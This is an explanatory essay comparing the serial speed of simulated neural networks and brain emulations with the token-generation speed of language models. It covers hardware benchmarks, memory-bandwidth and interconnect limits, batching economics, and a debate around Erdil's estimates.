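Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence was a brain emulation on fast hardware. Researchers can test part of that idea by timing how long a computer takes to simulate one second of activity in a network of neurons. Small networks on special hardware have run up to 10,000 times faster than real time, while networks with as many neurons as a human brain have run dozens to hundreds of times slower. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so these figures measure the speed of simulated neurons rather than the speed of thought.

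### What sets an emulation's speed

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) proposes making an emulation by scanning a brain in fine detail and writing a program that updates each simulated part by a fixed rule. The rules determine which state comes next but not how soon, so given the same inputs, a slow computer would produce the same thoughts as a fast one, only later. In principle, researchers could therefore speed up the mind by running it on a faster computer, without understanding how the brain works as a whole.

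The size of that machine depends on how much detail an emulation needs, which nobody knows. The next table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for three levels of detail, with the years when they expected a million dollars to buy enough computing power to run an emulation at human speed. The last column multiplies the operations by a million.

| Level of detail | Operations a second at human speed | Year a million dollars would buy them | Operations a second at a million times human speed |
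|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neurons that send spikes | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 to 2042 | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Electrical activity in each part of every neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 to 2068 | 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Chemistry in each part of every neuron | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 to 2087 | 10<sup>31</sup> |

Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that computing would become ten times cheaper every 3.7 to 6.4 years. At that rate, the budget that first paid for an emulation at human speed would pay for one a million times faster 22 to 38 years later. The earliest date in the table was too optimistic. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) put the supercomputer El Capitan at more than 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second in 2024, and the typical price of a supercomputer at 600 million dollars. Running even the simplest model at a million times human speed would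 take about 670,000 such machines and cost 400 trillion dollars.

Extra machines add throughput, but an emulation must still compute its time steps in order. Many simulations use steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so each 5-millisecond neural step requires fifty of them. In each 0.1-millisecond step, the computer updates the neurons and passes on their spikes before starting the next. The table below shows the time available for each of these steps at different emulation speeds, and how far a signal can travel in that time at half the speed of light, its usual speed in a circuit board.

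| Speed relative to biology | Real time for one step | Cycles of a 2 GHz chip | Distance a signal can travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 200,000 | 15 kilometres |
| 20 | 5 microseconds | 10,000 | 750 metres |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 2,000 | 150 metres |
| 10,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 20 | 1.5 metres |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.2 | 1.5 centimetres |

At a million times biological speed, a 2 GHz chip would have to complete five simulation steps in every clock cycle. A clocked machine can't do that, and adding more chips wouldn't help. Longer steps would ease the problem but make the simulation somewhat less accurate. Circuits that change continuously avoid the problem because they have no steps to complete, and the fastest simulation described below uses such circuits.

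### Hanson's fast and slow emulations

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson asks how fast emulations would run if somebody had to pay for the speed. He calls them "ems" and names them by speed, so a kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed and a milli-em at a thousandth. Hanson expects the first ems to think about as fast as people. He expects most to move soon to a common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, or between 250 and 4,000 times.

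Hanson's post *Fast Em Bosses* treats the speed of brain emulations, or ems, as a matter of supply and demand. On the supply side, running an em twice as fast costs about twice as much over a wide range of speeds, because a brain has many slow parts working in parallel. One fast processor can simulate many neurons in turn. To double the em's speed, its owner can add a second processor and give each one half the neurons. An hour of the em's subjective time then uses twice the hardware for half as long, so it costs about the same as before.

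An owner can keep dividing the work this way until each neuron or synapse has its own hardware, as in Drexler's design. Hanson thinks the cost may stay proportional to speed up to about a million times human speed. Beyond that, each extra 1 per cent of speed adds more than 1 per cent to the cost, and the premium grows without limit as the em nears the highest possible speed.

Hanson's case for such high speeds starts with how fast signals travel. Nerve fibres carry them at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, and circuit boards carry them between one million and 300 million times faster. If travel time limits an emulation's speed, that ratio is the maximum speedup. But Hanson recognises that simulated neurons would also have to work out more quickly which signals to send. His typical emulation would have 10,000 clock cycles for each neural step, while one running at a million times human speed would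 have ten.

An hour of subjective time would cost an em the same at 100,000 times human speed as at 1,000 times, so cost alone would not keep most ems near the lower speed. But ems also have to talk to one another, and delays too short for people to notice would seem long to a fast mind. Suppose two speakers can tolerate a one-way delay of a tenth of a second, and their words travel at half the speed of light. At human speed they can be 15,000 kilometres apart. At 1,000 times human speed the limit is 15 kilometres, about the width of a large city, and at a million times it is 15 metres. A message from London to New York takes 37 thousandths of a second, which would seem like 37 seconds to an em at 1,000 times human speed.

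Hanson expects typical speeds to fall slowly as the em economy grows, because its cities will spread out and signals will take longer to cross them. His figure of 1,000 therefore depends as much on guesses about city size and the value of meetings as on guesses about computers. An em that worked alone, on mathematics for example, would have less reason to stay at the common speed.

An owner could also save money by slowing an em down, but the em's memory has to be stored at any speed. Once storage makes up most of the cost, slowing the em further saves almost nothing. From the relative prices of memory and processing, Hanson estimated that the slowest ems would run at about one ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a millionth to a hundred-trillionth, according to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. At the middle estimate, an em running since the beginning of the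 universe would have experienced about a year.

### A square millimetre of cortex

Developers have timed one small network on many different machines. The network, published in 2014, models all the neurons and synapses beneath one square millimetre of cortex, with roughly 100,000 neurons and on the order of a billion synapses. Its simple neurons fire when their charge reaches a threshold, and the charge gradually leaks away between inputs. At first, a computer needed several minutes to simulate one second of activity.

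The model is harder to simulate than its size suggests because its neurons have their natural number of connections. Larger networks are less densely connected, which makes them easier to simulate for their size (*Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, 2021). *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) compares the results of the competition that followed. A run is valid only if its spikes have the same statistics as those of a reference run. The speeds below are simulated time divided by real time, so a speed of 1 is biological speed.

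| Year | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 0.05 |
| 2018 | 12 linked computers | 0.4 |
| 2018 | one graphics processor | 0.5 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 |
| 2021 | one graphics processor | 1.4 |
| 2022 | 2 linked computers | 1.9 |
| 2022 | 345 programmable chips | 4 |
| 2023 | one graphics processor | 3.7 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 programmable chips | 20 |

SpiNNaker is a neuromorphic machine made of many small processor cores that run at only 200 million cycles a second. Its designers had planned for time steps of one millisecond, but the brain model needed steps a tenth as long to behave correctly, and the machine at first ran twenty times slower than biology. A year later, better software and a different division of the work let the same type of chip match biological speed.

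*Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) distinguishes running in real time at every step from doing so only on average. A machine can finish ten simulated seconds in ten real seconds and still be late on the steps in which many neurons fire together. SpiNNaker finished every step on time, which a simulation must do to control a robot.

The fastest digital system, neuroAIx, uses chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Its designers built dedicated circuits for updating neurons and had the chips fetch connection strengths from memory before they were needed. They also added long-distance links between the chips so that spikes reach their destinations in fewer hops. Each simulation step took 5 microseconds, less time than ordinary linked computers need just to exchange spikes.

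The neuroAIx chips were made with a much older process than the graphics processor of the same year, yet the system ran more than five times faster. The arrangement of the hardware mattered more here than transistor speed, the starting point for the million-fold predictions. In the speedup formula, a speed of 20 corresponds to an overhead of 500,000 cycles per neural step.

Delays between parts of the machine will make further gains difficult for ordinary hardware. A graphics processor works in batches, and each takes at least 2.5 microseconds to start. GeNN, the program used for the graphics-processor speeds in the table, starts four batches per step, so it can't run much faster than ten times biological speed even if the calculations take no time. At a hundred times biological speed, a step lasts one microsecond. An older link between computers takes 5 microseconds to deliver a message,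 and a modern one takes about half a microsecond.

Senk and colleagues think that programmable chips and SpiNNaker's design could reach 100 times real time with newer manufacturing, but that conventional processors will struggle to reach 10 times without better algorithms. The 20-fold speed may no longer be the record, because work on faster hardware continues. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026), for example, covers simulations on chips that keep their memory beside their processors.

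Neuroscientists want this speed because learning in a brain takes minutes or hours, and running many simulations side by side often doesn't help, since the result of one suggests what to try in the next. A fast mind would be useful for the same reason. But the benchmark does not include learning. The 345-chip system regenerated its connections from random numbers whenever it needed them, which saves memory but suits only synapses that don't change. Simulations that include learning will take more computing, and the timings also exclude setting up the network.

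### A circuit for every neuron

BrainScaleS-1, a neuromorphic system from Heidelberg University, represents each neuron with an analogue circuit instead of calculating its behaviour. The circuit's voltage rises and falls as a neuron's does, but 10,000 times faster. One silicon wafer holds 384 chips, with 196,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapse circuits in total. In 2025 its developers ran a reduced version of the cortex model on one wafer at this speed, completing ten seconds of activity in a thousandth of a second.

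This is also the speed that Yudkowsky and Soares calculated for human-quality thinking. BrainScaleS-1 shows that simple electronic neurons can run that fast, even on chips made with a manufacturing process from around 2000. It does not show whether such neurons could do what a brain does.

The developers had to shrink the model because the wafer has too few synapses for it. Each neuron circuit also accepts fewer inputs than a real neuron receives, so they joined several circuits to make one neuron, which reduced the number of neurons available. They replaced the model's synapses with a type that the hardware could imitate.

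A brain with 100 trillion synapses would need about 2.3 million such wafers. Lemaréchal and colleagues measured a median delay of 10.2 milliseconds between areas of cortex, which would shrink to about a microsecond at 10,000 times biological speed. A signal travels about 150 metres in that time, so the builder would have to fit the wafers for connected areas into a space about that wide.

Energy would be a bigger obstacle. BrainScaleS-1 uses up to 12 billionths of a joule each time a spike reaches a synapse, which is 16,000 to 630,000 times the estimates for a brain that Senk and colleagues cite. At Cannell's figure of 100 trillion synaptic operations a second, a brain-sized version would need 1.2 megawatts at human speed and 12 gigawatts at 10,000 times human speed, the output of about a dozen power stations. Drexler's machine was to run at a million times human speed on 15 megawatts, because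 he assumed it would use the same energy per operation as a brain.

### Brain-sized simulations on supercomputers

In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan announced a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. The university's team and researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle modelled almost ten million neurons in 86 regions, joined by 26 billion synapses. They represented each neuron as a branching tree of compartments, so its voltage could differ between branches. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation* gives 32 seconds as the maximum.

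The mouse cortex simulation runs slower than a real mouse brain but far faster than earlier simulations. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 simulation on an IBM supercomputer, with 22 million neurons of six compartments each and 11 billion synapses. It needed 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity, about 190 times as long as the mouse cortex simulation. The newer simulation used a much larger computer and a different model, so the comparison is only a rough guide to progress.

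Zanichelli and colleagues describe two human-scale simulations. In 2021 a Japanese team modelled the cerebellum, which helps control movement and contains most of the brain's neurons. In 2023 Lu and colleagues simulated as many neurons as a whole human brain contains. The speed of their simulation depended on how often they made the neurons fire.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed |
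|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, detailed neurons (2025) | almost 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 0.03 |
| Human-scale brain, simple neurons (2023) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 0.008 to 0.015 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, simple neurons (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 0.0017 |
| Brain-sized network, simple neurons (2005) | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 0.0000002 |

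A 2005 simulation by Eugene Izhikevich took 50 days to produce one second of brain activity. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), Lu and colleagues' account of their own work, lists other early attempts. One, on the K computer, took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 1.86 billion neurons with 11.1 trillion synapses.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, have since simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. They rate the run at 24.44 quadrillion arithmetic operations a second, which measures throughput rather than how long the machine took to simulate one second of brain activity.

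None of these networks is a copy of a person's brain. Lu and colleagues estimated connections from brain scans that divide the brain into blocks three millimetres wide, each containing many neurons. They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled scans of people looking at pictures, and reached a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. Such scans measure changes in blood oxygen over several seconds, so the match is weak evidence that the model reproduces individual spikes.

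An emulation would need a brain's actual connections. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre and contains some 16,000 cells, only 104 of which people had checked in the original release. Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation also includes synapses that change with experience. Without lasting changes to its synapses, a simulated person could not form new memories.

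### Why large networks fall behind

The large simulations run slowly mainly because each processor simulates so many neurons. A single graphics processor ran the square-millimetre benchmark at 3.7 times biological speed. Lu and colleagues' simulation put about six million neurons on each processor, 60 times as many, and ran at best 240 times slower than the benchmark. Measured by spikes arriving at synapses, the load on each processor was about 25 times as large. The heavier load therefore accounts for a factor of 25 to 60 of the slowdown, which leaves a factor of 4 to 10 for older processors, more complicated neurons and communication.

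The computing load was partly a choice because, as Sandberg and Bostrom noted, researchers usually pick a network that fills their computer and accept whatever speed results. They expected even early emulations to run close to human speed, because researchers could run shorter experiments instead of slower ones. The human-scale runs so far have been at least 65 times slower than human speed, though nobody needed them to be faster.

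Having nearly as many processors as neurons doesn't by itself make an emulation fast. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku used about seven million cores (48 per node) for ten million neurons, and it ran 32 times slower than a mouse. Each core had to calculate the voltage in every compartment of a detailed neuron and handle thousands of synapses, largely one after another, whereas the neuron circuits in BrainScaleS-1 all change at once. The mouse neurons were also much more complex, so the difference in speed can't be credited to separate circuits alone.

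A formula in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap helps to show how much of the time goes on spikes. For a simulation that advances in fixed steps,

computing per simulated second = *c*<sub>U</sub> × *N* ÷ *dt* + *c*<sub>P</sub> × *F* × *N* × *p*

Here *N* is the number of neurons, *dt* the length of a step, *F* the firing rate and *p* the number of synapses per neuron. The computation needed to update one neuron is *c*<sub>U</sub>, and the computation needed to deliver one spike to one synapse is *c*<sub>P</sub>. The second term is proportional to the firing rate, so if no neuron fires, only the first term remains.

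Lu and colleagues' simulation took 65 seconds per simulated second at its fastest and 119 at its slowest, with firing rates from 7 to 30 spikes a second. If the fastest run had the lowest firing rate and the slowest had the highest, and the time rises linearly with the rate, a simulated second without spikes would take about 49 seconds. Delivering spikes would then take a quarter of the time at the lowest rate and nearly 60 per cent at the highest. Real cortical neurons average about one spike a second or less, and at that rate the share would be smaller. But the 49 seconds also includes any time processors spend waiting for one another at each step, so the calculation can't fully isolate the time spent on communication.

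Feng and colleagues' measurements show why supercomputers transmit spikes inefficiently. On average, each of their processes (a program running on part of a node) sends messages of only 357 bytes to about 19,000 others. The links between nodes reach full speed with messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so messages this small would use about 4 per cent of a link's capacity.

The processors spend little of their time on arithmetic. CerebroSim's 24.44 quadrillion operations a second is about 1 per cent of its nodes' peak. The mouse simulation reached an estimated 7.31 quadrillion, less than 2 per cent of the more than 400 quadrillion that GeekWire (2025) gives for Fugaku. These low figures suggest that the processors are waiting for data, but don't show whether it is coming from memory or from other nodes. Arithmetic has sped up faster than data movement for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report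 that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and link capacity 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates make arithmetic 59,000 times faster, memory 110 times and links 29 times.

Feng and colleagues use the brain's delays to reduce the time processors spend waiting. A spike that takes many steps to travel along its axon doesn't have to reach the other processor immediately, so the program can send it early, bundled with others, while the processors do other work. With these methods, CerebroSim kept 94 per cent of the ideal gain in speed when the team spread a network of fixed size over more nodes. Within the range they tested, extra hardware increased speed almost proportionally, as Hanson assumed.

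Communication time between nodes limits the speed of a simulation. One hop between LineShine's nodes takes 1.07 microseconds, so a simulation that had to wait for one hop in every 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time could not exceed 93 times biological speed. A machine that kept neighbouring neurons on the same chip could run faster, because spikes between distant areas have more time to arrive. With the 10.2-millisecond delay between areas, one hop would still arrive in time at about 9,500 times biological speed. At a million times, the same spike would have 10 nanoseconds to arrive, a hundredth of the time the hop takes.

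## Language models on graphics processors

Processors that run language models, like those in large brain simulations, seem to spend much of their time waiting for data. Moving data and sharing each chip among many users account for most of the gap between a language model's speedup and its chip's component speed ratio.

### Why a model writes one token at a time

A language model has to generate tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. After "The patient should", for example, a model might continue with "rest" or "not", and the words that fit next depend on which one it produced.

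Language models can read text faster than they can write it. All the tokens of a prompt exist before the model starts, so a chip can process thousands of them in a single pass. A model can read a 10,000-token document within seconds, but at 50 tokens a second it needs 200 seconds to write one of that length.

Each pass involves a sequence of steps. The model represents a token as a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer multiplies that list by large grids of weights, the connection strengths learned in training. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts four of these matrix multiplications that a standard layer must do in order. Two belong to attention, which draws on earlier tokens, and two transform the result. Some models run both parts of the layer side by side, which shortens the sequence to two. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights,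 has 80 standard layers, so each token needs 320 multiplications in series.

Operators can shorten the wait a little by having a small, fast model guess several tokens ahead. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, keeps those before the first wrong one, and resumes from that point. This helps most with predictable text.

### Erdil's 20 milliseconds

In early 2024, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimated the time per token from the behaviour of Nvidia's A100, which runs at 1.41 GHz. Its memory accesses take tens to hundreds of cycles each, and starting a job takes longer still. Together these delays mean that the chip needs about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, for any matrix multiplication at all. A multiplication large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy takes at least 100 microseconds. Erdil assumed a model with about 100 layers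 and two multiplications in series in each:

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

The model therefore writes 50 tokens a second, 15 times the human baseline.

The same figures give the overhead per neural step. At 1.41 GHz, 20 milliseconds is about 28 million cycles. A person talking takes 300 milliseconds over a token, long enough for 60 neural steps at 200 a second. So

28,200,000 cycles ÷ 60 neural steps = 470,000 cycles per neural step

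The A100's component speed ratio is 1.41 billion ÷ 200, or about seven million. Dividing that by 470,000 again gives a speedup of 15. The earlier figure of 670,000 cycles was higher because it was based on a 2 GHz chip.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow 1,000 cycles for each neural step. At that rate, an A100 would have only 43 microseconds for a whole token, and a single efficient matrix multiplication takes more than twice that long.

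Erdil's figure of 20 milliseconds applies to an operator who uses the chip efficiently. An operator willing to waste most of the chip's arithmetic capacity could use smaller multiplications. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, so the model would write about 1,100 tokens a second, or 330 times the baseline. The overhead would fall to about 21,000 cycles. The shortest possible time depends on how quickly the weights can reach the arithmetic units.

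### Reading the weights

Because a graphics processor keeps most of a large model's weights in separate memory, it has to read each weight that the model uses again for every token. Even if everything else took no time,

minimum time per token = bytes of active weights ÷ memory bandwidth

Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, reads 3.35 terabytes a second. A model with 35 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 70 gigabytes, so each token needs at least

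70 gigabytes ÷ 3,350 gigabytes a second = 21 milliseconds

That is 48 tokens a second, almost the same as Erdil's estimate for the A100. The two figures are close partly by chance, since a model half the size would take half as long to read.

Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs 70 billion operations. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic for a token takes about 71 microseconds. Reading the weights takes about 300 times as long.

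Those 71 microseconds last 124,000 clock cycles, because the chip has 35 billion weights to apply and can apply only about 280,000 in each cycle. The synapses in a brain don't have to take turns, because each one applies its own strength. If arithmetic were the only delay, this model would be about 4,200 times faster than a person talking, with an overhead of about 2,100 cycles per neural step. That overhead is only twice what Yudkowsky and Soares allowed, which suggests that their figure was more reasonable for computing than for memory.

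Newer chips read faster. Nvidia's B200 can read about 8 terabytes a second, so it reads the same 70 gigabytes in 8.75 milliseconds. The model could then write 114 tokens a second, or 34 times the baseline. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two would double the speed to 69 times the baseline, but might make the model less accurate.

The formula counts only active weights because many large models have a mixture-of-experts design. Their layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few for each token. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion weights, of which 95 billion are active for each token. With one byte per weight, reading the active weights at a B200's bandwidth takes 12 milliseconds per token. Reading all 2.4 trillion would take 300 milliseconds per token, which is about the pace of human speech.

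### Why operators batch users

A chip that serves one user leaves its arithmetic units idle for most of those 21 milliseconds. Operators therefore run many conversations together, so that the chip reads a weight once and applies it to every user's next token. This is called batching. Erdil calculates how many users can share a chip before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading:

batch size = bytes per weight × operations a second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

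For an H100 with two-byte weights, this is 2 × 990 trillion ÷ (2 × 3.35 trillion), or about 295 users. Each user could still receive 48 tokens a second, while the chip's total output would rise from 48 to about 14,000 tokens a second. An hour of running the chip costs the same either way, so each token costs about 1/295 as much.

In practice, even the first 295 users slow one another down, which this simple model leaves out. For every token, the chip must also read the stored results of attention from earlier in that user's conversation. Users can't share these results, so batching doesn't spread the time needed to read them, and longer conversations take longer to read. If several chips run a model together, they also have to exchange more data as the batch grows. Erdil estimates that with 100 users per chip, this can add 16 microseconds to each exchange, and a large model may need hundreds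 of exchanges per token.

Mixture-of-experts models lose some of their advantage too, because different users' tokens need different experts. If each token uses one expert in every *s*, and the choices are random, the share that the chip has to read for *b* users is

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)<sup>*b*</sup>

When each token uses one in 16 of a model's experts, a single user's token requires about 6 per cent of the experts. Tokens for 16 users together require 64 per cent, and tokens for 64 users require 98 per cent, so the chip then reads nearly the whole model for each round of tokens.

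An operator who wants faster answers can use smaller batches, but each user then has to pay for a larger share of the chip. Erdil tried to calculate this trade-off between price and serial speed. The speeds that customers see depend on which combination of price and speed the operator chooses.

### Adding more chips

The other way to shorten the reading time is to divide the weights among several chips, so that each reads only its own part. The chips must then combine their partial results after every multiplication. In simplified form, Erdil's formula for a small enough batch is

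time per token = 2 × *h* × *L* × *m* × (√*G* − 1) + *W* ÷ (*G* × *B*)

Here *G* is the number of chips, *W* the bytes of weights and *B* the memory bandwidth of one chip. *L* is the number of layers, *m* the number of multiplications in series per layer, and *h* the delay for a message from one chip to the next, about one microsecond. The square root appears because each grid of weights is best cut along both sides, so that only about √*G* chips have to combine any one result.

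Adding chips shortens the time needed to read the model's weights but lengthens the delays between chips, so even an operator with unlimited money would reach a point where more chips slow the model down. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, which a single H100 would need 42 milliseconds to read if the weights fit in its memory. With 26 chips, reading takes 1.6 milliseconds and the delays add 2.6, for a total of 4.2. With 100 chips, reading takes only 0.4 milliseconds, but the delays grow to 5.8, so the model runs slower than with 26.

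The next table gives Erdil's results for five models on H100s. The GPT-4 figures are based on a published guess at the model's design. The last two columns convert the speeds into this comparison's units, using a component speed ratio of 8.8 million for an H100 running at 1.755 GHz.

| Model | Best number of chips | Maximum tokens a second | Times the human baseline | Cycles per neural step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
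| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 | 290 | 30,000 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 | 70 | 125,000 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 | 44 | 198,000 |
| PaLM-540B | 79 | 86 | 26 | 340,000 |
| GPT-4 | 173 | 56 | 17 | 522,000 |

These limits are optimistic because they leave out long conversations and part of the delay in each exchange. Erdil's more careful estimate, based on Nvidia's software, is that chips need at least 6.8 microseconds to combine one result. Llama 3 70B needs 320 such exchanges for each token, which take 2.2 milliseconds. That would limit it to about 460 tokens a second, or 138 times the baseline, even if reading and arithmetic took no time. In 2024 the fastest provider using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second and Llama 3 8B at about 400.

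Erdil concludes that for large models spread over many chips, delays between chips matter more than memory bandwidth. In the formula for Llama 3 70B, doubling the bandwidth and readjusting the number of chips to the best value raises the limit by about 30 per cent, while halving the delay raises it by more than 50 per cent. A set of B200s, with 2.4 times the bandwidth of H100s and the same delays, could serve the model at about 333 tokens a second, which is 100 times the baseline but only 1.4 times the H100 limit. A faster clock would help even less, since neither term of the formula includes the clock rate.

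Model size affects speed more predictably. Erdil finds that the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, if all of them are active. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at their fastest, on Google's AI chips. The largest had 68 times as many weights as the smallest and took eight times as long.

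Shrinking the model therefore can't make it anywhere near a million times faster than a person. A model with 8 billion weights that writes 400 tokens a second is 120 times faster than a person talking. By the square-root rule, it would have to shrink to about 115 weights to be a million times faster. Long before it got that small, the rule would surely stop holding and the model would lose the ability to write a sentence.

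### Speeds in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, regularly measures how fast they write through their public services. The following table uses results from its *LLM Leaderboard* and, for the low end of one range, its *GPT-6 Astra*. Each range covers the model's settings for how much work it puts into an answer. The overhead assumes a component speed ratio of ten million.

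| Model | Tokens a second | Times the human baseline | Cycles per neural step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 156 to 235 | 47 to 71 | 142,000 to 214,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 89 to 99 | 27 to 30 | 337,000 to 375,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77 to 94 | 23 to 28 | 355,000 to 433,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54 to 70 | 16 to 21 | 476,000 to 617,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 to 67 | 14 to 20 | 498,000 to 741,000 |
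| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 39 | 12 | 855,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 30 | 9 | 1,100,000 |

Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and fastest current model, and Artificial Analysis scores it well below Opus for intelligence. One B200's bandwidth would allow 84 tokens a second for the Qwen model's active weights, but the model runs at less than half that speed. A few models are much faster. Celeris-1 reaches 1,581 tokens a second, 474 times the baseline, and Mercury 2.5 reaches 1,178, or 353 times the baseline, but neither has an intelligence score on the leaderboard.

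Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top places. The token rates above are for their predecessors, because the later Artificial Analysis leaderboard ranks speed by minutes per task instead of tokens per second. Token rates also don't account for how much a model writes before it answers, which can include thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning.

Some customers pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a service that runs Claude Opus 5.5 up to 2.5 times faster without changing what the model can do. At that maximum, the measured standard speeds would rise to about 190 to 235 tokens a second, or 58 to 71 times the baseline. The price is 40 dollars per million output tokens. An hour of writing at 200 tokens a second would cost about 29 dollars and produce as many words as a person speaks in 60 hours. Anthropic has since extended the service to Claude Fable 5.2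 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a service with the same maximum speedup for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic says only that the extra speed comes from a faster configuration of the same model. Smaller batches would explain both the speed and the price. Whatever the method, a factor of up to 2.5 in the ordinary speed of these models comes from how their makers run them rather than from the models themselves.

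Chips have improved since early 2024, but the most capable models still generate about 50 tokens a second, the speed Erdil calculated for the hardware of that time. This is probably partly because developers have used the better hardware to run larger models and serve more users. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

### AI is fast at whatever it can do

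Several readers of Erdil's essay thought it understated how fast AI already was. One argued that whenever AI has learned to do a task at all, it has done it far faster than people, and gave arithmetic, writing and making pictures as examples.

Erdil replied that "far faster" can mean very different numbers. A language model writes perhaps 20 times faster than a person types, but a computer multiplies large whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person does. The advantage became much smaller as the task became more general, so the figure for arithmetic can't be used to predict the speed of general thinking.

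Erdil also gave a counterexample. In 1997 chess programs on ordinary home computers could match the best human players only if they had far more time to think. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov that year, needed a supercomputer to match him in the same amount of time. People usually say a program that needs extra time can't yet play at the top level, rather than calling it superhuman but slow, so by the time they agree that a machine can do a task, it is usually already fast. Another commenter doubted the example because, given days for each move, people found better plans while programs of the period gained little. But that compares players who both have more time, whereas Erdil claimed that the program could match a person if only the program had more.

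Another reader accepted that early AI systems could be slow but pointed out that they soon became faster. Computers became many times faster every decade, so any program that ran slowly when it reached human level would have become faster than people within about twenty years. This is a fair account of chess, but it gives less support to predictions about language models. Their speed depends on memory and the links between chips, which have improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed.

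The comparison also depends on the human task. One commenter calculated that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, at least 100 times what a developer writes. The same model is only 15 times faster than a person talking, because people speak much faster than they write code. The commenter admitted that models in early 2024 could produce little beyond routine code. Erdil answered that speed means little without quality. A program that picks tokens at random would be faster than either GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 took longer to produce each token than GPT-3.5, but Erdil considered it fair to say that GPT-4 thought faster about a hard problem.

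A reader gave the best answer to this, proposing to compare people and machines on the hardest tasks that both can do. On that test, the reader put language models at 10 to 100 times human speed, which matches the measured token rates. Erdil objected that by the same logic a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. The reader agreed, since a calculator is faster at the tasks the two share, and added that the pace of history depends on speed at work such as research. Models could not do research on their own in early 2024. As they take on harder work, the objection about quality weakens and their serial speed becomes a more useful measure.

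Erdil had also argued from throughput that the language models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. The brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about as many as an H100, and a language model needs 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> for each token, so a brain has enough computing capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. A critic replied that the chip's figure describes work a user can get out of it, whereas the brain's figure estimates the computation needed to imitate the brain's internal activity. The critic is right about serial speed, since nobody can run a language model on a brain, and a person with all that capacity still talks at 3.3 tokens a second.

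### A design choice is not a limit

Other replies accepted Erdil's account of existing chips but denied that it showed how fast a machine could think. The chip engineer who proposed a separate circuit for every connection thought nobody would build one soon, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon and electricity. On this view, models run at 50 tokens a second for commercial reasons. The paid fast modes support this view, as does the difference between Erdil's 100 microseconds for an efficient multiplication and the A100's minimum of 4.5 microseconds.

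Another commenter observed that very few operations in a matrix multiplication have to wait for others. If a machine adds the products in pairs, it can multiply by a matrix 10,000 numbers wide in one round of multiplication and 14 rounds of addition.

These figures can be used to estimate roughly the shortest possible time per token for Erdil's model. If each round takes eight cycles, a matrix multiplication takes 120 cycles and 200 in series take 24,000, compared with the 28 million that the A100 spends on a token. The overhead would be 400 cycles per neural step, well within Yudkowsky and Soares's allowance, and the model would write about 17,600 times faster than a person talks. The order in which the model's steps must happen therefore accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of the A100's cycles, and the rest come from how it stores weights and shares its circuits.

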